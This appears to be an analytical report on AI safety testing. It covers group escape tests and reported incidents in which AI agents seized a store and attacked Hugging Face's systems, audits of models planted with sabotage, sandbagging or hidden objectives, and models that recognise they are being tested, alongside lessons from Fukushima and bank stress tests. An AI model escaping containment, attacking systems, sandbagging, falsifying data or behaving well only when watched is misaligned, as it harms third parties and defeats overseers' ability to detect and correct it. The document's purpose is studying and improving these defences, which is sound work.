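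Joint success is the share of groups that complete a harmful task, minus the share that would have done so without communicating. A group of 100 agents has a hundred times as many attempts as one agent and may succeed more often for that reason alone, so testers need to compare it with 100 separate agents that have the same total budget. The difference shows how much communication added. The test should also record which agent contributed each step, since a group can succeed even if no member did anything that looks serious by itself.

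Testers should time both how long a monitor takes to notice the agents and how long people take to stop them. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert the day after the agents took over the store in June, which would score well in a test that timed only the alert, but staff didn't shut the store down until eight days later. In July, agents reached the internet 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. The agents at Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours to gain broad control, so even a next-day response would have been too late to prevent it.

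A full programme of such tests would cost about $24 million, based on AISI's figure of $85 for one full-length attack with Opus 4.6. Two settings for each of the four conditions give 16 combinations, and 59 clean groups of 300 agents for each combination would take 283,200 agent runs. Testers can save most of this money by measuring spread in small studies first, then running large groups only where the reproduction number is near or above 1.

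The tests can also cause the harm they are meant to predict. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can't currently guarantee to keep agents from swarming and escaping. Trajectory now recommends strictly isolated environments even for tests that have nothing to do with hacking, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. A drawback of isolation is that agents may behave differently if they recognise a mock website, as some did in October. Testers can reduce this problem by making mock websites more convincing, but they can't undo an attack on a real one.

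### An unreleased model without its usual safeguards

OpenAI stresses that the July breach came mainly from a research prototype that it never intended to release, running without the protections in its products. This is a serious reason to doubt that the breach predicts how customers' agents will behave. In preliminary experiments with an evaluation OpenAI built after the breach, its production software and instructions cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked.

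Safeguards that cut risk a hundredfold for one agent could help even more in a group. In the earlier example, they would lower each agent's chance of finding a way out from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of 1,000 agents did so from 63% to 1%. With 100,000 agents, that chance would be back at 63%. But if the safeguards also made each agent a hundred times less likely to pass on a bad message, a reproduction number of 6 would fall to 0.06, and one agent's escape would rarely become a group attack. This depends on whether the safeguards work as well on an agent reading encouragement from hundreds of others, which testers can only find out by testing a group.

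Other evidence weakens the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to customers, also took part in the July attack, though without its usual safeguards. One of its agents repeated another agent's method and ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* found that agents built on publicly available models took offensive actions that nobody had requested, including disabling security defences. If Trajectory identified its model correctly, the October agents had the safeguards that come with Google's public service, although these may be weaker than a finished product's full protections.

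The objection also doesn't apply to everyone at risk. Hugging Face was the victim of a test, and developers will keep testing unreleased models with safeguards off. Attackers can choose software with no safeguards against misuse. In the case Help Net Security describes, one agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours and ran up to 14 at a time. Perplexity's access controls blocked every attempt, but the same operation got into two other companies.

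## Testing whether a suite would catch a known failure

Staff at Tarn Cottages can check their suite by running it on a copy of the assistant that they have given a known flaw. If the suite doesn't report a failure, a clean result for the real assistant is no evidence that it lacks that flaw.

Programmers have checked tests like this for decades. In mutation testing, which Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described in 1978, a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small error in each, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". It then runs the program's tests on every copy. If the tests catch the error in 80 copies out of 100, the programmer can look at the other 20 to decide which tests to add. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could catch them, and people often have to pick these out by hand.

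In AI testing, the flawed copy is a positive control, a model known to have the flaw or capability testers are looking for. Testers make one by changing a model's standing instructions or by training it to misbehave. They need to choose the kind and size of flaw carefully, because the same suite can be excellent at finding some flaws and useless for others. The table gives the chance that the 520 English messages at Tarn Cottages would reveal each of six planted flaws, assuming staff score every answer correctly.

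| Planted flaw | Chance that the suite reveals it |
|---|---|
| Leaks a code in 1 conversation out of 100 | 99.5% |
| Leaks a code in 1 conversation out of 1,000 | 41% |
| Leaks a code in 1 conversation out of 10,000 | 5% |
| Leaks a code whenever the guest writes in Swahili | 0% |
| Leaks a code only after three weeks of messages | 0% |
| Believes false notes from other copies | 0% |

The suite was certain to miss the last three flaws, because nothing in it could trigger them. Staff could have found the Swahili gap before launch by planting that flaw and running the suite, but only if someone had thought of Swahili.

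### What a clean run is worth

A suite that raises an alarm about every model would catch every planted flaw, so testers also need to run it on acceptable models. Kaur calls the detection rate on flawed models q₁ and the alarm rate on acceptable ones q₀. The evidence from one clean run is

|log₂((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))| bits

As long as q₁ is higher than q₀, each bit halves the odds that the model is flawed.

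Suppose the suite raises an alarm for 90% of flawed copies and 10% of acceptable ones. A flawed copy then has a 10% chance of a clean run, and an acceptable copy has a 90% chance. Because a clean run is nine times as likely for an acceptable copy, it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the copy is acceptable. If the probability of a flaw was 50% before the test, a clean run lowers it to 10%.

Now suppose staff count every reply that mentions the key safe as a leak, even if it only tells a confirmed guest where to find it. The suite still catches 90% of flawed copies, but it also raises an alarm for 85% of acceptable ones. A clean run then provides only 0.58 bits of evidence and lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 40%. An alarm is even weaker evidence, because it is only 1.06 times as likely for a flawed copy as for an acceptable one.

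Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. This rate is a poor measure of how much evidence a clean result provides, because both versions of the suite succeed against 90% of flawed copies. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests catch these models.

Success rates also depend on how testers count attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab cites research by Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) in which harmful requests that made no attempt to get around the safeguards had an 83% success rate against the small model Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers set the model to answer more randomly, sampled 50 answers to each request, and counted the request as a success if any answer was harmful. The 83% figure can't be compared with a success rate based on one answer per request.

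Testers need a fair number of models to measure q₁ and q₀. If staff catch nine of ten flawed copies and raise one false alarm on ten acceptable ones, the true q₁ could be as low as 61% and the true q₀ as high as 39%, each at 95% confidence. At those limits, a clean run would provide 0.6 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. With a hundred copies of each kind and the same percentages, a clean run would provide at least about 2.4 bits.

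### Searches for planted flaws

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the way its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. They then ran an auditing game, in which teams who didn't know what was wrong with the model had to find out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams and one flaw, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models, so it didn't measure how often teams would raise false alarms.

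*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team could distinguish models that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test, from harmless ones. One team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless models, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits. A second team spent 160 person-hours examining them. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. In a further 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. Training restored the hidden abilities of both sandbaggers but sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

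Auditors did better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to evade the audit, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor then identified all five models correctly within two hours. With so few models, this result is still consistent with a catch rate (q₁) as low as 37% and a false-alarm rate (q₀) as high as 78%.

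The automated agent's scores and summary reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but lost these when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The human found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. A developer who published only the averages would have missed those two saboteurs.

To compare auditing tools on more models, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions combined two ways of planting the behaviour (training on example conversations or on documents describing it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw. A run counted as a success if any guess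 was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools that read the model's internal workings helped on certain models, but one that altered them to make the model more honest cut success to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they didn't have. The benchmark measures q₁ under generous scoring, since wrong guesses carried no penalty, and it can't measure q₀ because all 56 models were flawed.

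*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows why q₀ matters. It tested whether auditors could spot harmful changes that agents make to the software around them. Extra training raised one small model's detection of planted tampering from 48.2% to 83.4%, but the model also flagged 81.2% of the harmless changes planted as controls. By Kaur's formula, the model's failure to flag a change provides only about 0.18 bits of evidence that the change is harmless.

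| Search | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | By 3 of 4 teams | Not tested |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues, human and agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of runs | Not tested |
| *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, trained model | 83.4% of harmful changes | 81.2% of harmless changes |

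### The flaws that auditors missed

Flaws that appear in most conversations are easier to find than flaws that need a particular trigger. In the AuditBench experiments, the agent using ordinary chat found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. It rarely caught a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, because it had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent caught this flaw in 29 of 32 runs on the two versions trained less strongly against confessing.

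Auditors also missed flaws after seeing the evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries described this pattern directly, but the auditing agent mistook it for flattery.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier set of agents, one of which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with those that were hard to trigger. The AuditBench agent found self-promotion reliably, so a kind of flaw that is hard to find with one combination of model and auditor may be easy to find with another.

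Auditors find a flaw more easily when the model's outputs state it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use. Auditors found racial bias most often and age bias least often, and their success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's outputs stated its bias. This is worrying because audits may miss flaws that a model's outputs don't state.

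### Planted flaws and natural ones

A detection rate for planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, because brief training on one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the model. Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training may instead make a flaw harder to find than one that arises naturally. For instance, a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't have to write out any reasoning that reveals the sandbagging.

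Success in AuditBench depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. For the same 14 behaviours, average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type most resembles a naturally flawed model, so a developer should report detection rates for several types.

Old models with natural flaws that people discovered later are another kind of positive control. OpenAI ran a test of this kind when it simulated the GPT-5.1 release and found the calculator hacking. Anthropic's agents likewise brought out behaviours that the company had already described in Claude 4. These flaws are realistic, but because people have already noticed them, they may be easier to find than flaws that are still hidden.

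None of these experiments planted a compound flaw or one that needs many agents. Each AuditBench model has a single planted behaviour. The closest to a compound flaw is a behaviour that needs a particular trigger, such as the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. The saboteurs could have done serious damage, but each acted alone in tasks of limited length.

Mutation testing assumes that tests good enough to catch simple errors will also catch most combinations of them, which is called the coupling effect. The Tarn Cottages case is a reason to doubt this for AI systems, because the booking and messaging tools each did what staff intended, so there was no simple error to catch. Staff would have to plant a compound flaw to measure q₁ for it, for example by making the assistant leak codes only in long Swahili conversations. For a group failure, they could make one of 300 copies write false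 notes and see whether the suite reports the spread.

### Broken tasks

A suite can also miss a dangerous ability because its tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems in which automatic tests decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. The auditors found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The percentage doesn't apply to the whole set because the audit covered only problems that o3 had struggled with, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the set.

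OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names the original programmers chose, which a model could match only by guessing or memorization.

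If 30% of tasks reject every honest solution, a model that can do all the others scores 70%. A developer that had promised extra safeguards at a score of 75% would never have to apply them, however capable its models became. Dishonest solutions raise scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The two errors can partly cancel out, producing a believable score that measures neither ability nor honesty. Unsolvable tasks can also change how agents behave, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

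Running a known correct solution through each task catches some faults, but it misses tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. To catch those, testers need several correct solutions written independently by different people. AI models can also help find faults. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models checked 50 tasks from BIXBench, a biology benchmark, and together identified 83.3% of the known faults exactly. All five missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio".

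### Scoring errors

Even when the tasks are sound, a scorer can get the answers wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the rate that a suite will report, on average, as

d × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the true harm rate (p) is 1 in 1,000, and the scorer detects 90% of harmful answers (d) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (f). The suite reports a harm rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true one, and more than nine out of ten flags are false. If the developer then halves the true rate, the reported rate falls only to 1.04%.

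A scorer that misses half of all failures doubles the number of trials needed. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,990 clean trials instead of 2,995.

Scoring errors can also make one model look less safe than another even when both give harmful answers equally often. Some models produce confused answers when attacked, and a scorer may mistake the confusion for harm more often with one model than with the other. Prompts may also be mislabelled. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps among its harmful prompts.

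Testers can measure d and f by mixing answers that experts have already labelled into the batch and counting the scorer's mistakes. The labelled answers should include some from every model being compared, since an error rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's.

### Models that recognise a test

A flawed model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. The detection rate measured on planted flaws will then be too high, unless the planted models do the same. If s is the share of runs in which the flawed model recognises the test and behaves like an acceptable one, the real detection rate is

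(1 − s) × q₁ + s × q₀

The real detection rate is 50% when q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.1 and s is 0.5. A clean run then provides 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17, so testers need nearly four clean runs to get the evidence they expected from one. If s is 0.9, a clean run provides only 0.13 bits.

Nobody has measured s directly for a leading model, but testers can count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this for GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned a test in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low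 rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had little time for testing.

These percentages can't simply replace s in the formula, because a model may mention a test and behave as it would have anyway, or recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also uses another model to look for cases where Astra's reasoning about oversight seems to lead to its good behaviour, but acknowledges that this cannot prove what caused the behaviour.

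*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tests whether a judge model can tell test conversations from real ones, as OpenAI did with its simulated coding tasks. This measure doesn't depend on what the tested model writes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), classified coding audits as real use only 4.6% of the time when an automated agent had generated them from scratch, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure rose to 32.8% when the agent could use real instructions, tools and code.

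Realistic surroundings did little to make an implausible story convincing. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge was almost never fooled, even with the borrowed material. Rewriting the story raised the share of cases in which the judge was fooled to 15.0%, and adding the borrowed material to the rewritten story raised it to 19.3%. OpenAI came closer to realism by replaying its employees' coding tasks, where a judge mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. That method works only for tasks that people have already given to a model, so it can't be used for most catastrophes.

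Making the coding audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about that model, but Kissane and colleagues warn that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. Their judge also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests, so a test of dangerous behaviour may look artificial even if it is well designed.

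Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In simulated hacking tests by AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. It often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only because it correctly believed the setting was fake, the runs would be weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. But according to OpenAI's card, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their task in earlier incidents.

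The most direct way to measure the loss in detection would be to plant a flaw that disappears whenever the model recognises a test. Treutlein and colleagues list models with such flaws as future work. The saboteur models they audited did not try to hide their flaws, so the audit's perfect score is little evidence that it would catch a model that did.

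## Exercises that go beyond the expected threat

Even a suite that catches every planted flaw only produces warnings, and somebody has to act on them. Suppose a monitoring program at Tarn Cottages reports at two in the morning that the assistant has sent 40 door codes to the wrong people. Someone has to read the alert, decide whether to believe it, switch off the assistant, change 40 codes and wake the guests. Testing the assistant won't show whether staff can do this, so the company has to test its staff too.

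### Discussions, drills and full-scale exercises

*Continuum of Exercises*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), separates exercises in which people discuss a response from those in which they carry one out. In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, a facilitator describes an incident and participants explain what they would do. In a partial drill, they perform some of the response and simulate or skip the rest. For example, the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* describes "functional" exercises, in which managers make decisions in real time but usually only pretend to move people and equipment. In a full-scale exercise, participants carry out the whole response.

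| Exercise | At Tarn Cottages | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Staff talk through the night of the 40 codes | Nobody knows who is allowed to switch off the assistant | Whether the switch works |
| Partial drill | Staff switch off a copy of the assistant and time it | The switch takes 20 minutes to work | Whether anyone would decide to use it at two in the morning |
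| Full-scale | Staff handle the whole incident at night, with actors as guests | The person changing the codes is also the only one answering the phone | How staff would cope with 400 codes |

Discussions are cheap and can expose gaps in a plan, but participants may assume that each step will work. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that had to pause its tests because a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. A team that only discussed the switch would not have found the fault. Discussions can also end without a clear result. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a security researcher who compares badly planned exercises to a game of Dungeons and Dragons. One remedy is to set a measure of success beforehand, such as a maximum response time.

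"Full-scale" describes how much of the response people carry out, not how large the threat is. The organisers choose the incident, and in a functional exercise they may use a list of planned events to keep participants within set limits. A company can therefore run a realistic exercise every year and never learn what would happen in an incident larger than the one in its plan.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

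On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off all outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The plant's protections worked as planned at first. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the three operating reactors shut down automatically and the available emergency diesel generators started.

The tsunami then reached the plant. Security Magazine quotes the agency's investigators, who found that the defences could withstand waves of up to 5.7 metres and estimated that the largest waves exceeded 14 metres. The flood left the plant with one working emergency diesel generator and no other source of power. Cooling failed, and the cores of three reactors melted.

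An exercise based on a 5.7-metre wave would have gone well, because the defences would have held and the generators would have kept running, giving staff time to restore the outside power. The actual wave was more than twice that height and flooded the generators, the backup on which the rest of the plan depended. Planners could not treat the loss of outside power and the loss of the generators as independent, because the earthquake both cut the outside power and produced the wave.

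In 2015 the IAEA reported that Japanese planners had assumed a nuclear plant would never lose all its electricity for more than a short time. Operators believed such a severe accident was unthinkable, and neither regulators nor the government challenged that belief.

Better forecasts alone would not have solved the problem. According to a summary of the report posted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishworkers, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had received higher estimates of the possible tsunami but took no interim measures. The regulator did not require TEPCO to act promptly. Staff were also not fully prepared to lose power at several reactors at once.

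### Raising the hazard until something fails

Two weeks after the earthquake, European leaders asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) describes the resulting programme, which covered more than 140 reactors. ENSREG, the European group of nuclear regulators, calls the tests targeted reassessments of safety margins. They were engineering studies rather than physical trials.

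An ordinary safety assessment checks whether a nuclear plant can survive the worst flood its designers planned for. In the stress tests, operators started with the hazard in the plant's design and considered larger ones to find the point at which an essential function, such as cooling, would fail. They also assumed that the plant lost its outside power supply and then its backup generators as well, however unlikely these losses were. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* notes that operators had to state how long they would have before fuel damage became unavoidable.

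Operators also had to look for points at which a small increase in the hazard would cause a sudden failure. *Belgian stress tests* (2011), the instructions issued by the Belgian regulator FANC, calls this a "cliff-edge effect" and gives the examples of water rising over a protective dike and batteries running out after all other power is lost.

Suppose a plant is designed for a 5-metre flood, and its generators stand behind a 6-metre dike. A flood of 5.9 metres does no damage, but one of 6.1 metres stops every generator. The plant's margin, the difference between the flood it was designed for and the flood that defeats it, is one metre. Both this plant and a plant with a 10-metre dike would pass a test at 5 metres. The margin also helps engineers compare repairs. Raising the dike to 7 metres would double the margin, but a flood that came over the dike would still stop every generator at once.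 If one generator were moved uphill, it would keep running after water came over the dike.

One weakness of the nuclear stress tests could also affect an AI version. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR (2011), judged the operators' reviews adequate but found that they had concentrated on showing compliance with modern design standards, which the tests were supposed to go beyond.

A critique published by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament (2011) objected that the tests set no criteria for a "robust" plant. This is a fair objection, because nobody can judge a one-metre margin without first deciding how much is enough. The tests also left out terrorism. Attackers can target the weakest part of a plant's defences, so a margin measured against accidents may be worth much less against a deliberate attack.

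### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure, so it doesn't need to choose a threat size at the start. Britain's financial regulator began requiring these tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

The failure of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, shows why it can help to test beyond the expected threat. In 2007 it could no longer borrow from the financial markets that funded it, although few of its customers had stopped paying their mortgages. A test that only raised the number of unpaid mortgages, no matter how far, would have missed the danger.

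Suppose a bank has £6 billion in cash and repays £1 billion of loans each week, normally with new borrowing. If lenders refuse to renew the loans, the cash will last six weeks. If savers also withdraw £2 billion a week, it will last two weeks. The bank's managers then ask what could cause both at once, such as a rumour about its losses or a cyberattack that locks customers out of their accounts.

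An AI developer could begin with a scenario in which agents have taken broad control of another company's systems, as they did at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours. If the developer needs two hours in drills to notice a problem, three to work out its cause and one to shut down the agents, staff have seven of the 13 hours left to decide on the shutdown. The developer would then list what could delay that decision for seven hours. For example, the only person with authority might be on a flight, or staff might think the alert was part of an authorised test.

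This method makes people consider incidents larger than the one they planned for, because they can't stop at a scenario that the organisation survives. It doesn't show how likely the failure is, and it still relies on people to think of the causes.

### AI exercises from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* repeats the agency's press release, which describes a four-hour discussion but gives no results. CISA promised a guide to sharing information during AI incidents and published it in January 2025.

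RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers 26 games about loss of control over AI, using five scenarios, including a surprise cyberattack and a European energy crisis. Another report in the series describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. This finding comes from what players did and thought in two-hour games that RAND scripted, so it's a good reason to time real agencies on the same task, but it doesn't measure how fast they are.

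Developers have disclosed very little about such exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies planning for a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. The planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, which would not help staff detect or stop an attack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment.

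| Exercise | Scenario and assumed size | Who took part | What organisers recorded | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA tabletop, June 2024 | One incident involving one AI system | More than 50 experts from government and industry | No measurements given | Press release and a later guide |
| RAND loss-of-control games, 2025–26 | Five crises, each the subject of a separate game | Players in 26 games | Players' views on decisions and plans | Report |
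| RAND societal warfare games, 2025–26 | One foreign campaign that grows from propaganda to physical attacks | Players acting as policymakers, including former federal officials | Players' views and difficulties | Report |
| OpenAI's exercises | Not disclosed | OpenAI's teams | Not disclosed | A spokesperson's statement |
| UK authorities' exercise, planned for December 2026 | Several AI incidents at once, number not given | Financial authorities | Planned focus on coordination | Announcement |
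| Bank of England stress test, planned for 2027 | Disruption involving frontier AI, size not given | Financial institutions | Planned focus on response and recovery | Announcement |

Every completed exercise in the table is a discussion or a game, as far as the public accounts show. None of those accounts reports a size at which detection or response failed.

### Proposals for financial stress tests

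The two planned exercises in the table followed pressure from Parliament. In January 2026, the Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would prepare for market shocks that automated systems might trigger (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026).

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), agreed that such tests are valuable. She described plans to add AI to the Bank's existing tests but did not commit to a separate AI test. An industry group that the Bank helps to lead had already published two scenarios of AI-enabled attacks for firms to use in their own exercises.

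Breeden also described work with other countries on simulations of "herding", in which AI trading agents all react to an event in the same way. Suppose every £100 million of sales lowers prices enough to make agents sell another £50 million. That second round leads to £25 million more, and so on, until total sales reach £200 million. If each round is a fraction r of the one before, then

total sales = first sales ÷ (1 − r)

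At r = 0.9, the total is £1 billion. At r = 1, the formula no longer applies because the selling never dies out by itself. A simulation could look for this threshold by gradually raising the share of trading done by similar agents. A test at one fixed share could easily stay below the threshold.

By July the Bank's concern had shifted towards cyberattacks. Its governor, Bailey (2026), wrote that frontier AI "raises the bar" for a "severe but plausible" scenario, the standard that firms use when they plan for disruption. He expected future tests to put more weight on attacks that disrupt many firms at once and leave less time to respond. This is a sensible correction, but the standard still depends on what planners find plausible, and Japan's planners had thought a long loss of all power implausible.

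In the Bank of England's 2024 *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, firms supplied data on hypothetical disruptions and discussed their responses in workshops. Despite its name, this was closer to a discussion exercise than a full-scale one. The 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud computing provider, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. Taking part is voluntary.

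Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario. In a survey by the two regulators, 88% of responding firms expected the hacking abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) describes a test of AI's wider effect on markets as only one of several options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but combines it with a global recession, so its results may not show how much damage the fall would do alone.

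### A test to breaking point for an AI developer

An AI developer could use drills to find out how large an incident its staff can handle. It would build an isolated copy of its network and fill it with scripted programs in place of AI agents. The programs would leave harmless markers and try to contact a dummy server. Because they follow a script, they can't find a new way out of the isolated network, as a model might.

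Observers would record when the first alert arrives, when staff identify the cause, when they decide to stop the programs and when the last program stops. They also need to define failure in advance. In this exercise, staff fail if any program is still running four hours after an incident begins. Four hours is less than a third of the time the agents needed at Hugging Face.

Suppose the developer has 12 responders, and containing an incident with 10 agents takes 6 hours of work in total. On a day when everyone is on duty, the team can do 48 hours of work within the limit. The developer then makes the exercise harder in three ways:

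- using 1,000 agents doubles the work for each incident;
- extending the exercise to three days means that half the team is resting when an incident begins;
- starting three incidents at once triples the work.

| Agents per incident | Length of exercise | Incidents at once | Hours of work needed | Hours of work available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One shift | 1 | 6 | 48 | Contained |
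| 1,000 | One shift | 1 | 12 | 48 | Contained |
| 10 | Three days | 1 | 6 | 24 | Contained |
| 10 | One shift | 3 | 18 | 48 | Contained |
| 1,000 | Three days | 1 | 12 | 24 | Contained |
| 1,000 | One shift | 3 | 36 | 48 | Contained |
| 10 | Three days | 3 | 18 | 24 | Contained |
| 1,000 | Three days | 3 | 36 | 24 | Failed |

The first exercise uses an eighth of the team's capacity, so the team could handle up to eight times the load. Any one or two of the increases would stay within that limit, but all three together would exceed it, because they multiply the load by 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

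The developer would find the margin by adding incidents until the team failed. With these figures, the full team can contain eight small incidents at once during a shift, but only two large ones during the three-day exercise.

The figures are invented, and real work doesn't divide so neatly. If only one engineer can cancel the agents' logins, and each incident takes her two hours, a third simultaneous incident will miss the limit no matter how many colleagues she has. A discussion might not reveal this, because each team could correctly say it would ask her for help.

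Observers should record failures of detection and response separately, because they need different fixes. Hiring more responders won't help if the first alert arrives after five hours, and a better monitor won't help if the alert arrives in ten minutes but staff take five hours to act on it. OpenAI's response to its June 2026 alert had the second kind of delay.

One success at a given size is weak evidence. Repeating the exercise helps less than repeating a test of a model, because people learn from each run. A team that has practised on seven smaller incidents may do better on the eighth than it would in a real emergency. The developer can reduce this effect by using different shifts and varying the order of the exercises. If it can run only a few, it could start with the hardest and try the easier ones only if staff fail, to find out which increase caused the failure.

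### The case for ordinary drills

Drills of a fixed size have advantages over more extreme exercises. An organisation can repeat the same drill every few months and see whether its staff are getting faster. A regulator can give several firms the same scenario and compare them, whereas firms given a scenario so large that they all fail may look equally bad. Small drills also take less staff time: a four-hour discussion among 50 people takes 200 person-hours, while keeping 50 people on duty around the clock for three days takes 3,600.

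Critics of extreme exercises can also object that the exercises have no natural stopping point. After a test with 1,000 agents, someone can always ask for 10,000, or for 10,000 during a power cut. A margin test partly answers this objection, because the organisers stop when the response fails and don't have to define the worst case in advance. But they still have to use their own judgement to choose which conditions to make more severe and to decide whether the margin is large enough.

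The most serious objection is that an exercise can cause harm. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* warns that full-scale exercises create safety problems, particularly when they use props and special effects. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. AI agents have already reached real websites during tests. Even an exercise that causes no direct harm can occupy the people needed for a real incident, or lead them to dismiss a real alert as part of the drill.

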